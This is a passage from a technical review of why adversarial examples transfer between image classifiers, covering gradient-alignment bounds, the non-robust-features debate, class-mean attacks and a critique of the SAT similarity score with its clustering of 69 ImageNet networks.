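The limits require both networks to be smooth. A network is β-smooth if moving the input by a distance d changes its gradient by a vector of length at most β·d. A small β means the gradient changes slowly, and β = 0 means the loss is linear. The limits also use the smallest and largest cosines between the two networks' gradients over all inputs and labels, written c_low and c_high, instead of an average.

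For an untargeted attack that always fools the source, and networks that make no mistakes on unaltered images, the lower bound becomes

P(transfer) ≥ 1 − (ε − m₁)/(ε − m₂) − ε/(ε − m₂) · √(2 − 2c_low)

Here m₁ is roughly the shortest distance at which the source changes its prediction on any image, and m₂ is roughly the longest distance at which the target does. The attack has to be longer than m₂. Curvature lowers m₁ and raises m₂, so the guarantee weakens as the networks become less smooth. It also weakens as the two networks' gradients become less similar, because the square root grows.

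With an attack of length 3, m₁ = 2 and m₂ = 0.5, the bound guarantees transfer in at least 60% of cases if the gradients are perfectly aligned. The guarantee drops to 6% if the smallest cosine between the gradients is 0.9, and disappears below 0.875. The bound uses the smallest cosine, and in the tests on digits, even the best-aligned pair of networks had an average cosine of only 0.88.

The numbers above are also favourable because m₁ is larger than m₂, without which the bound cannot be positive. This requires every image to be closer to the target's boundary than any image is to the source's. Two identical networks can never meet this condition, so the formula guarantees nothing for them, even though every successful attack on one transfers to the other. The lower bound correctly shows that better alignment allows a stronger guarantee, but it also depends on the target being more fragile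 than the source.

The upper bound rests on a neat piece of geometry. If two gradients point in different directions, no single step can line up perfectly with both. Let ξ₁ and ξ₂ be the networks' average losses on unaltered images, B the largest size of either gradient, and ℓ the smallest loss that either network assigns to a wrong label on those images. Then

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − ε·B·(1 + √((1 + c_high)/2)) − β·ε²)

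provided that the denominator is positive. Making the gradients perpendicular everywhere reduces the factor in brackets from 2 to about 1.71, which is not a large change. Suppose that the average losses are 0.05 each, ℓ is 5, ε·B is 1.5 and β·ε² is 0.5. Then at most 6.7% of attacks transfer between networks with identical gradients, and at most 5.2% between networks with perpendicular ones. If β·ε² rises to 1.9, the limit for perpendicular gradients goes up to 18.5%, and for identical gradients it reaches 100% and rules nothing out.

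The bound is low even for identical gradients because few attacks can succeed on either network when the budget is small, the networks are confident and their gradients are limited in size. Much of the protection therefore comes from the robustness of each network rather than from any difference between them.

### Why different gradients do not prevent transfer

Two boundaries can lie very close together while their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. This happens, for example, when both boundaries zigzag at 45 degrees and one rises wherever the other falls. The gap between them is never larger than the height of one zigzag, and any attack that goes past the zigzags crosses both boundaries. Smoothness rules this out because it limits how sharply a gradient can turn.

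*TRS* also reports an experiment on this point. The researchers trained groups of networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the cosine between their gradients. For some groups, they added a penalty on large gradients near each image, which makes the networks smoother. They then attacked each group as a whole. The table gives the share of images that the group still classified correctly.

| Attack | Cosine penalty only | Cosine and smoothness penalties |
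|---|---|---|
| One-step FGSM, ε = 0.02 per pixel | 56.1% | 44.2% |
| PGD with 50 steps, ε = 0.01 per pixel | 0.0% | 50.5% |

The cosine penalty alone gave better protection against a single-step attack but none against PGD, even at half the perturbation budget. This is to be expected if the penalty changes the gradients at the image itself while an iterative attack finds a shared weakness a short distance away. The evidence is indirect, though, because these attacks target a whole group of networks directly rather than transferring between its members. Smoothing also makes each individual network harder to fool, and the researchers found that it contributed slightly more to the result than the cosine penalty.

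*Reducing Adversarial Example* (2019) gives a stronger role to the cosine similarity between gradients. It describes training networks to have different gradients so that an example that fools one does not fool the other, and concludes that gradient similarity alone is a significant cause of transfer. This conclusion can be consistent with a more limited role for the cosine, because lowering it may reduce transfer under particular attacks without guaranteeing low transfer under others.

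Attacks can also transfer for reasons that do not involve gradients. Another theorem in *TRS* applies to two accurate binary classifiers and an attack whose altered inputs are statistically hard to distinguish from ordinary ones. If each classifier errs on at most 2% of ordinary inputs, the attack fails on the source 1% of the time, and the two distributions of inputs differ by at most 5% (in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event), then the attack fools the target at least 90% of the time. The condition on the inputs is strict, because an image with faint but unnatural noise can look normal to a person and still be easy to tell apart statistically. The theorem may therefore not cover ordinary adversarial examples.

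### Linear models and beyond

For linear models, the link between transfer and similarity is exact. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* considers sets of models that perform almost equally well on the same data. Let the attacked model have weights ŵ and another model weights w, with labels y of +1 or −1. The other model is right when its margin, y · (w · x), is positive. An attack of length ε on the first model changes the second model's margin to

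y · (w · x′) = y · (w · x) − ε · ‖w‖ · cos(w, ŵ)

This is the formula of Demontis and colleagues, but here it is exact because a linear score has the same gradient at every input. If the weights have length 1 and the loss is exponential, the attack multiplies the second model's loss by e^(ε · cos(w, ŵ)). With ε = 2, the loss grows by a factor of about 6 when the cosine is 0.9 and about 1.8 when it is 0.3.

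The paper also proves that, under a strong enough attack, the better-aligned of two models always ends up with the higher loss. Transfer rates may not show this difference, because if both cosines are positive, a strong enough attack makes both models wrong on every input and both rates reach 100%. The theorem therefore gives more support to a similarity score based on the rise in loss than to one based on counting mistakes.

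For other kinds of model, the paper gives a much weaker result. The error rates of two models on a set of attacked inputs can differ by no more than the share of those inputs on which the models disagree. This also holds for neural networks, but it nearly restates what transfer means, because the disagreement has to be counted on the attacked inputs themselves. It cannot be used to predict transfer from how often two models agree on ordinary data.

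The researchers tested that prediction separately with decision trees on six tabular datasets, such as credit and criminal records. For each dataset, they created adversarial examples against the best tree and measured how well the other trees classified them. Trees whose predictions on ordinary data differed more often from the best tree's tended to classify the adversarial examples better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of the six datasets. The relationship was weaker on the other two, where some trees classified the adversarial examples well even though their predictions on ordinary data were the same as the attacked tree's.

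## Shared features in the data as a source of transfer

The input gradients of separately trained networks often point in similar directions, even when their designs differ. One explanation is that the networks learned the same patterns from similar data. An attack that disturbs such a pattern can fool any network that relies on it. If this explanation is right, a successful transfer shows that two networks use the same pattern, but they may have little else in common.

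### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, developed this explanation for a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

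E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker makes the worst change δ that the budget allows:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.5 for each of two features. If an attacker can lower the first feature's value of y · f(x) by at most 0.1 on every input, the average stays at or above 0.4 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower the second's by 0.8, the average falls to −0.3, so the feature is non-robust and indicates the wrong class on average.

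Ordinary training uses any feature that predicts the label, whether the shape of an ear or a faint texture that people overlook. Two networks trained on different samples of the same kind of data are therefore likely to learn many of the same non-robust features.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment in four steps:

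1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a new class for each training image, and alter the image slightly so that the network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the altered image with the new class. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

They chose the new classes either at random or by a fixed rule, such as assigning every dog image to the class "cat". When the classes are random, the visible content of an image has no systematic relation to its label. Under a fixed rule, the visible content predicts the wrong label, so a network that learned only from that content would get nearly every test image wrong.

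The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing among the ten CIFAR-10 classes would give 10% accuracy. Only the small alterations linked the images to their new labels in a way that could help on the test, so the alterations must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images of those classes.

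Some of those patterns may be robust. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy reached with random labels. Such features are less likely to explain the results with the fixed rule, because a faint trace of the new class would have to outweigh the plainly visible old one.

Ilyas and colleagues then connected these features to transfer. They used a ResNet-50 to make a set of altered images with labels assigned by a fixed rule, and trained networks of five designs on that set. Attacks from a ResNet-50 transferred more often to the designs that did better on ordinary test images, as one would expect if transfer depends on how readily a network learns the source's non-robust features. However, five designs are a small sample, and some may learn better than others from any misleading dataset.

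### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a network also has adversarial examples of another kind. Nakkiran's attack is a targeted attack with a second term in its loss. It lowers

L(f, x′, y*) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where f is the source and the fᵢ are ten other networks trained for the same task. The first term pushes the source toward the chosen wrong label y*, while the second keeps the other ten on the right one. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and Nakkiran tested transfer on a new ResNet-18 that was not among the ten. Transfer here means that the new network gave the same chosen wrong label.

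The last column of the table gives results from a repeat of the mislabelling experiment. A network was trained on the adversarial examples with every label moved to the next class, and the column shows its accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Attack | Success on the source | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy after training on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
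| Nakkiran's attack, 8/255 per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's attack, length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The networks trained on Nakkiran's examples assigned the shifted label to 75.9% and 70.8% of ordinary test images, so they had learned from the visible content and had learned almost nothing useful from the alterations.

A second example shows that a network can be fragile even when the data has no fragile patterns. Nakkiran generated images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can separate the two classes even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training images, including the mislabelled ones. It then misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network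 was still robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

Ilyas and colleagues said in a reply published with Nakkiran's article that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They added Nakkiran's examples to their comparison of the five designs, and the new point fell on the same trend line. These examples did not transfer or teach a new network anything useful, which strengthens the case that ordinary transfer depends on shared features.

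The two experiments support treating successful transfer as a sign of shared features, but they also show that failed transfer is hard to interpret. Nakkiran's source and target networks had the same design and training data, so they were about as similar as separately trained networks usually get. Yet with the same limit on perturbation length, the transfer rate was 82.5% for one attack and 1.7% for the other. Nakkiran designed the second attack to avoid transfer, so ordinary attacks should not fail this badly.

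### An attack computed from the data alone

Transfer can also happen when nobody has used a source network at all. Tramèr and colleagues computed an attack from the average image of each class. Let δ be half the difference between the average of class +1 and the average of class −1. The attack moves every image a distance ε toward the average of the other class:

x′ = x − ε · y · δ/‖δ‖

It is easy to see why this fools a linear model with the score w · x + b. If the two classes are equally common, the margin y · (w · x + b) averages w · δ over the original images. The attack lowers that average to

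w · δ · (1 − ε/‖δ‖)

In an accurate model, w · δ is normally positive, so the average becomes negative once ε exceeds ‖δ‖, and the model must then get some images wrong. The argument works for any weights with w · δ > 0.

The theorem of Tramèr and colleagues extends this to models with the score w · φ(x) + b. In a neural network, φ stands for everything before the last layer. Let Δ be the cosine of the angle between w and the difference between the class averages of φ(x). Let a be how far the attack moves φ(x) toward the other class's average, and s how far it moves φ(x) sideways, both in units of half the distance between those averages. The attack fools the model on some inputs if Δ is well above the model's error rate and

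average a ≥ 1 + (√(1 − Δ²)/Δ) · average s

(The paper prints 1 − Δ instead of √(1 − Δ²). This appears to be a slip, because a vector of length 1 with a component of Δ in one direction can have a component of up to √(1 − Δ²) in a perpendicular direction.) With Δ = 0.6 and an average sideways movement of 0.5, the attack must move φ(x) an average of at least 1.67 units toward the other class. For a linear model there is no sideways movement, and the condition reduces to ε ≥ ‖δ‖.

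In a test on telling 3s from 7s in MNIST, the attack moved each image a distance of 4. A person could still read the digits easily, although some had a faint "ghost" of the other digit.

| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on shifted images | Δ | Meets the published condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
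| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the convolutional network still misclassified 24% of the shifted images. A version for all ten digits, with a limit of 0.3 per pixel, reduced accuracy to between 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional network. On the DREBIN apps, changing an average of fewer than 10 of the 1,000 features reduced accuracy from above 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

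Tramèr and colleagues found that linear and quadratic models for telling 3s from 7s were inaccurate when their weight vector was poorly aligned with the difference between the class means. They concluded that any accurate linear model and any accurate quadratic model for this task must share some adversarial examples. If such an example transferred, it would therefore show nothing about a particular pair except that both models are accurate. The transfer rate of a class-mean attack could serve as a baseline for a similarity score, since only transfer above that rate would be evidence about the particular pair.

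### Accurate and fragile models that share no attacks

Transfer is useful as a measure of similarity only if some pairs of accurate but fragile models do not share attacks. The MNIST variant from the same study provides such a pair. On the original 3s and 7s, attacks of length 4 transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues then changed two pixels at the centre of every image so that they had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s.

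The product of the two pixels now identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can use this pattern because it can multiply pixels, but a linear model cannot, because it only adds up weighted pixels and neither pixel's sign is informative without the other's. After training on the new images, both models were still easy to fool. An ordinary gradient attack fooled the linear model, and changing the sign pattern of the central pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither attack transferred to the other model, and fooling both required making both changes at once.

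Here the lack of transfer correctly indicates that the models rely on different features, even though they learned the same task from the same images. In Nakkiran's experiment, transfer was also lacking, but between networks that had much in common. We can't distinguish these two cases from a low transfer rate alone. However, the counterexample is artificial and depends on one model being unable to compute the pattern that the other uses.

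### Same mistakes and different mistakes

If an attack adds patterns that belong to a particular wrong class, two networks that use those patterns should make the same mistake. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, using three ten-class image datasets. They started from images that both networks classified correctly, kept the altered versions that fooled the source network, and recorded whether the target gave the right label, the source's wrong label or another wrong label.

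Most transferred examples caused the same mistake in the target as in the source. Across targets, the share of examples that fooled the target correlated above 0.99 with the share that caused the same mistake. Some of this correlation is automatic, because the second share makes up most of the first. Same mistakes also became more common as the inter-boundary distance shrank, with a correlation below −0.90.

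But even very similar networks sometimes made different mistakes. On STL-10, whose photographs are somewhat larger than those in CIFAR-10, about 20% of targeted one-step examples caused a different mistake in a network with the same design and initial weights as the source. Even a network and an earlier version of itself sometimes made different mistakes. With larger perturbation budgets, networks made the same mistake more often, but the share of different mistakes did not fall.

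Waseda and colleagues proposed that one altered image can contain non-robust features of two classes. For example, if an attack adds both "dog" and "frog" patterns to a picture of a cat, a network will answer "dog" or "frog" depending on which patterns it relies on more.

To test this, they altered training images so that one network assigned each image to a random class t₁ and a second network assigned it to another random class t₂. On CIFAR-10 this worked for over 90% of the images. They then trained new networks on the altered images, once with the labels t₁ and once with the labels t₂, and tested them on ordinary images. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results.

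| Networks attacked | New network | Accuracy with labels t₁ | Accuracy with labels t₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (t₁) and VGG-16 (t₂) | ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 10.2% |
| ResNet-18 (t₁) and VGG-16 (t₂) | VGG-16 | 53.9% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18s with the same initial weights | ResNet-18 | 50.1% | 59.2% |
| Two ResNet-18s with the same initial weights | VGG-16 | 54.1% | 58.9% |

New networks trained on the altered images with either set of labels could learn to classify ordinary images, so the same altered images contained useful features of two classes. The exception is the ResNet-18 trained on the labels meant for VGG-16, which did no better than guessing. It may have been unable to learn VGG-16's features, or the training run may have failed. Even the two ResNet-18s that had the same initial weights and differed only in the randomness of their training used the features differently enough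 for the attack to steer them to different answers.

If different mistakes come from features that networks use differently, an attack on several networks at once should favour features that they use in the same way. Waseda and colleagues compared targeted attacks made on ResNet-18 alone with attacks made on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 together. They used 5,000 images and took VGG-16 as the target network.

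| | ResNet-18 alone | ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that fooled ResNet-18 | 4,586 | 3,012 |
| Of these, VGG-16 made the same mistake | 426 (9.3%) | 842 (28.0%) |
| Of these, VGG-16 made a different mistake | 250 (5.5%) | 216 (7.2%) |

The joint attack fooled ResNet-18 less often, but among the examples that did fool it, VGG-16 made the same mistake as ResNet-18 about three times as often. The number of different mistakes fell, as Waseda and colleagues point out, but these mistakes made up a slightly larger share of the examples that fooled ResNet-18. The improvement is clearer as a share of VGG-16's errors, where different mistakes fell from 37% to 20%. Non-robust features can thus explain both kinds of mistake, but the researchers leave open whether other mechanisms contribute.

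The attack also affects how often two networks agree on the wrong label. Adding DenseNet-121 to the attack tripled the rate, even though ResNet-18 and VGG-16 stayed the same.

### Correlated features inside the networks

In all of these experiments, the evidence for features comes from how networks respond to images. Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for shared features in the activations of a late layer. They trained pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST with a penalty that pushed the networks' weights a set distance apart. The distance was unrelated to how often attacks transferred, so networks with very different weights can still share weaknesses.

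They then used linear regression to predict one network's activations, Z₂, from the other's, Z₁. The quality of the prediction is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction)/(squared deviation of Z₂ from its mean)

Compressing each network's activations to one number per image gave an R² of 0.991, meaning that one network's numbers were almost exactly a rescaled and shifted copy of the other's. The strong correlation between the full sets of activations also held for adversarial images.

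To test whether the correlation matters for transfer, Wiedeman and Wang trained other pairs with a penalty of roughly −log(1 − R²), which grows without limit as R² approaches 1. In the example they plotted, this lowered the R² of the compressed features to 0.605. FGSM and PGD attacks both transferred considerably less often between these pairs, although the difference shrank at larger budgets. With the penalty, the average accuracy of the convolutional networks rose from 94.5% to 95.4%, while that of the fully connected networks fell from 98.2% to 96.2%.

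This is better evidence than a correlation alone, because the researchers changed the features and observed the effect on transfer. But the penalty also changes how each network responds to pixels, so the experiment does not isolate linear correlation as the cause. Features in a late layer have to separate the ten digits, and two networks that both do this well will probably have correlated features, so a high R² there is not very surprising.

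Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that transfer reveals little about internal activations. A network with the score w · φ(x) can be turned into a second network by replacing its activations φ(x) with Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights w with Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same score for every image and every attack on the pixels transfers perfectly.

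Now suppose that an attacker adds a change δ directly to the activations. The first network's score changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), which can be quite different. If Q is a random rotation of H activations, even the best attack on the first network has little effect on the second. The ratio of the two effects has an average size of about

√(2/(πH))

For 512 activations this is only 3.5%, and the second score is equally likely to move in the same direction or the opposite one. Yet each network's activations are an exact linear function of the other's, so the R² used by Wiedeman and Wang would be 1.

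Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in practice. They trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed, and looked for a single change that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another. Pixel changes found on one network worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Changes to the activations worked on the original network but mostly failed on the others, with the first layer a partial exception. Transfer of ordinary pixel attacks is therefore evidence that networks compute similar functions, but it doesn't show whether they compute them in the same way.

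### When training methods or architectures differ

Networks trained on similar data do not necessarily share weaknesses if they learn from it in different ways. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares ordinary training on labels with three methods that learn without them: contrastive learning, which matches different versions of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in missing parts; and diffusion models, which remove added noise.

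One study used the approach of Ilyas and colleagues to make one set of images with mostly robust features and another with mostly non-robust ones. It trained networks on each set with ordinary training and three other methods, then fitted a linear classifier on the features each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The non-robust features worked well with ordinary training but much worse with the other three methods. Attacks made on a network trained by one method also hardly transferred to networks trained by another.

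Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method. Their test is somewhat biased toward this conclusion, because they extracted the features from networks trained on labels. A contrastive network may have non-robust features of its own that would be just as useless to networks trained in other ways. Either way, two networks trained on the same photographs can have few attacks in common.

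*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) attribute adversarial weakness to how networks store features. Both start from the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, and an attack can exploit the interference between them. If this is right, networks that learn the same features could still have different weaknesses, because they might arrange those features differently.

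*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* proposes two explanations for transfer between detectors of faked images. Detectors with the same backbone may respond to small changes in similar ways even after different training, and detectors with different backbones may learn the same non-robust cues from shared data. The researchers did not measure gradients or internal activations, so both explanations remain untested for these detectors.

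## A similarity score built from transfer rates

Hwang and colleagues developed Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT), which turns transfer rates into a single number for any pair of image classifiers. They first described the idea in October 2022 under the title *Similarity of Neural Architectures Based on Input Gradient Transferability*, and published the final version in 2024. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) classes SAT as a functional measure, which means it compares networks' outputs and ignores their internal activations.

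### From two transfer rates to one score

Comparing networks A and B takes five steps:

1. Take the test images that both networks classify correctly.
2. For each image x, make an adversarial example x_A on A and another, x_B, on B.
3. Give x_A to B and x_B to A, and count the mistakes.
4. Average the two error rates and express the result as a percentage.
5. If the average is below a small positive number ε_s, use ε_s instead. Then take the natural logarithm.

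As a formula, this is

SAT(A, B) = log( max{ ε_s, 100 · (1/2N) · Σ [ 1(A(x_B) ≠ y) + 1(B(x_A) ≠ y) ] } )

Here N is the number of images that both networks classify correctly, y is the true label, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The floor ε_s is needed because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and it is unrelated to the perturbation budget ε.

Suppose that 40% of the examples made on A fool B, and 20% of those made on B fool A. The average is 30%, and the score is log 30, or about 3.40. The count includes examples that failed to fool the network they were made on, and any wrong label counts as a mistake. (Pairs with higher scores did also tend to make the same mistake more often.)

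Hwang and colleagues attacked the networks using PGD with 50 steps and a budget of 8/255 per pixel. They used 5,000 images, a tenth of the ImageNet validation set, and compared only networks with accuracies between 79% and 83%. Two networks in that range can both be right on anywhere from 2,900 to 4,150 of the images, so different pairs are scored on somewhat different images.

A survey of many networks needs only one set of attacked images per network, not one per pair, because the same images can be tested on every target. To reduce the computation needed to add a new network, Hwang and colleagues suggest attacking only the new one and skipping transfer in the other direction. This one-way score had a correlation of 0.82 with the full score, which is not especially high given that the one-way rate makes up half of the average in the full score.

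### Converting scores back into rates

Raising e to the power of a score gives the average transfer rate as a percentage. The highest possible score is log 100, or about 4.61. A score of 4.23 corresponds to a rate of about 69%, 3.27 to about 26%, and 2.73 to about 15%.

Because the score is logarithmic, equal ratios between rates give equal differences between scores. Doubling the rate adds 0.69 to the score, whether it goes from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. This spreads out pairs with low transfer and squeezes together pairs with high transfer. Sampling error also affects the score more when the rate is low. When Hwang and colleagues compared the networks ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T on ten different samples of 5,000 images, the rate had a standard deviation of 0.77 percentage points. An error of that size moves the score by about 0.05 if the rate is 15%, but by only about 0.01 if it is 69%.

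Most of the published results average the logarithms of transfer rates over many pairs, so converting them back gives a geometric mean, which is never higher than the ordinary mean. For example, if one pair has a rate of 5% and another 45%, the ordinary mean is 25%, but the average score is 2.71, which converts to 15%. The survey's overall average of 2.73 could therefore correspond to an ordinary mean well above 15%.

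The score has no natural zero point for unrelated networks, because it does not subtract the errors that random noise would cause or the transfer expected between any two accurate networks.

### What the score can and cannot rank

Hwang and colleagues list three properties that they would like a similarity measure to have. Each network should be closest to itself, the order of the two networks should make no difference, and any other network should be strictly less close. (They write these conditions for a distance, which is small for similar networks, so the inequalities have to be reversed for SAT.)

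The score averages the transfer rates in the two directions, so their order doesn't matter, but averaging loses information. Rates of 60% and 0% give the same score as 30% and 30%. The two linear support vector machines that Demontis and colleagues tested, with rates of 80% and 11%, would score 45.5%, and the large difference in how easily they were fooled would be lost. A fragile network also still gets higher scores with every other network, even if the comparison is limited to networks of similar accuracy, because equally accurate networks can differ in how easy they are to fool.

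A network is guaranteed to be at least as similar to itself as to any other network only if the attack on it always succeeds. Suppose that PGD fools network A on 70% of images. Network B is more fragile, so attacks made on A fool B 90% of the time, while attacks made on B fool A 60% of the time. The average is 75%, so A's score with B is higher than its score with itself. This was not a problem in the survey, where the attacks fooled their own networks almost every time and each network's score with itself was close to 4.6. It can be a problem for adversarially trained networks, which resist PGD.

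Even with a perfect attack, SAT lacks the strict form of the third property, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge. Two different networks that share all their adversarial examples would score log 100, the same score a network gets with itself.

They also don't show that SAT obeys the triangle inequality, the rule that going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. If the score is turned into a distance by subtracting it from log 100, the inequality requires the rate between A and C to be at least the product of the other two rates. For example, if A and B have a rate of 50%, and so do B and C, then A and C would need at least 25%. But B might share one non-robust feature with A and a different one with C, while A and C share none, so their rate could fall below 25%. A chain of similar pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that the networks at its ends are similar, which matters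 when reading clusters or maps based on the scores.

### Does the score measure the gap between boundaries?

Hwang and colleagues argue that SAT approximates the difference between two decision boundaries. For two classifiers f and g with two classes each, they write the boundary at an input x as f_d(x) and g_d(x), and the quantity they would like to know as

∫ |f_d(x) − g_d(x)| dx

This integral runs over all possible inputs, so nobody can calculate it. The paper instead proposes counting the inputs for which the two boundaries differ by more than ε. According to the paper, SAT would do this with an ideal attack that moves each input just beyond the source's boundary. The count would not show how far the differences exceed ε.

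The argument has a problem if we take the ideal attack literally, because when the attacks on A and B go in the same direction, the average transfer rate is 50% whether the gap between the two boundaries is small or large. Suppose the boundaries of A and B lie 1/255 and 6/255 from an image, in the same direction. An attack that only just crosses A's boundary doesn't reach B's, so it doesn't transfer, but an attack that only just crosses B's has already crossed A's, so it does. The average would also be 50% if the boundaries were at 1/255 and 1.1/255, because one is still nearer than the other.

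The claim would hold for an attack that stops a fixed distance ε past the source's boundary, because it would transfer whenever the target's boundary was no more than ε farther away. PGD's budget instead limits the distance from the original image, and PGD keeps raising the loss after the source has made a mistake. The survey used a step size of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is more than three times the budget of 8/255, so a single step would take pixels to the edge of their allowed range. Such an attack would cross both boundaries in both of the examples above and give a transfer rate of 100% each time.

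In practice, SAT depends on the direction of the attack and the distance to the target's boundary as well as on the gap. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation assumes a suitable ε and boundaries that are not too far apart, and that they have no ideal attack. They rely on the strong correlation between PGD scores and those from several other attacks. This correlation makes it less likely that the ranking of pairs is peculiar to PGD, but it can't show that any of these attacks measures the gap.

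### Ten clusters among 69 networks

Hwang and colleagues applied SAT to all 2,346 pairs of 69 networks from a public library of ImageNet classifiers. Besides filtering by accuracy, they excluded networks trained on extra data, trained to imitate another network (distillation), or designed for very small or very large images. They classified 39 as convolutional networks, 10 as transformers, 8 as hybrids of the two, 3 as MLP-Mixers, and 9 as designs found by automated search.

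They then used spectral clustering to sort the networks into ten clusters, a number they chose themselves. This method treats the scores as link strengths in a graph and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. The last column of the table describes most, but not always all, members of a cluster.

| Cluster | Networks | Examples | Common traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | ViT-S, DeiT-B, ResMLP-S24 | Input layer cuts the image into patches of 16×16 pixels |
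| 2 | 8 | Swin-T, ConvNeXt-T, Twins-SVT-S | Patches of 4×4 pixels |
| 3 | 7 | PiT-S, XCiT-M24, Visformer-S | Transformers and hybrids |
| 4 | 6 | HaloNet-50, BoTNet-26 | Convolution with some self-attention, pooling in the input layer |
| 5 | 6 | SE-BoTNet-33, Halo2BoTNet-50 | Convolution with some self-attention, no pooling in the input layer |
| 6 | 12 | ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50 | Relatives of ResNet |
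| 7 | 6 | EfficientNet-B2, RegNetY-32 | Designs found by automated search |
| 8 | 6 | NFNet-L0, PoolFormer-M48 | Various convolutional designs |
| 9 | 7 | ViT-B, HRNet-W32 | A mixture of convolutional networks, a transformer and a hybrid |
| 10 | 4 | CSPResNet-50, CSPDarkNet-53 | Convolutional networks for images of 256×256 pixels |

Many of these groups make sense, even though the method had no information about the networks' designs. Hwang and colleagues also used the one-way score to check two networks from outside the survey. A ResNeXt-50 from another source joined the cluster containing the original ResNeXt-50, and a distilled version of DeiT-S joined the one containing DeiT-S. However, the groups are less distinct than the table suggests. The clustering uses a processed form of the scores, and the unprocessed scores show only what Hwang and colleagues call a "weak block pattern".

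To find out which parts of a design matter most, they described each network by 13 components, such as its base architecture, input layer, normalisation and activation function. They recorded which components differed between the networks in each pair, and trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict the similarity score from these differences. They then shuffled the data for one component at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

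The base architecture (convolutional network, transformer and so on) affected similarity most, followed by the input layer and the input resolution. Normalisation layers and activation functions also mattered, while convolutions designed to save computation had little effect. Hwang and colleagues conclude that large-scale features of a design affect similarity more than small-scale ones.

### Reading the weight of base architecture

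Hwang and colleagues' list of model components gives some reason for caution about ranking base architecture first. All ten transformers use layer normalisation and the GELU activation function, but among the 39 convolutional networks, only ConvNeXt-T uses both. When components nearly always occur together, a model of this kind can't reliably separate their effects. ConvNeXt-T ended up in cluster 2 with Swin-T and other transformers, which suggests that normalisation and activation function account for some of the effect. The architecture labels are also partly a matter of judgement. PiT-S counts as a transformer, while PiT-B, from the same family, counts as a hybrid.

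The input layer, by contrast, matches several clusters almost perfectly. Cluster 1 contains all seven networks that cut the image into separate 16×16 patches, and no others. Two of them, ResMLP-S24 and gMLP-S, are MLP-Mixers rather than transformers. Cluster 2 contains all seven networks with 4×4 patches, plus one with 8×8 patches. ViT-B, which uses 32×32 patches, is in cluster 9 with several convolutional networks, although its design is otherwise close to that of ViT-S in cluster 1. One possible explanation, which Hwang and colleagues did not test, is that an attack reflects the grid its source network uses to cut the image, and so works best on targets with the same grid.

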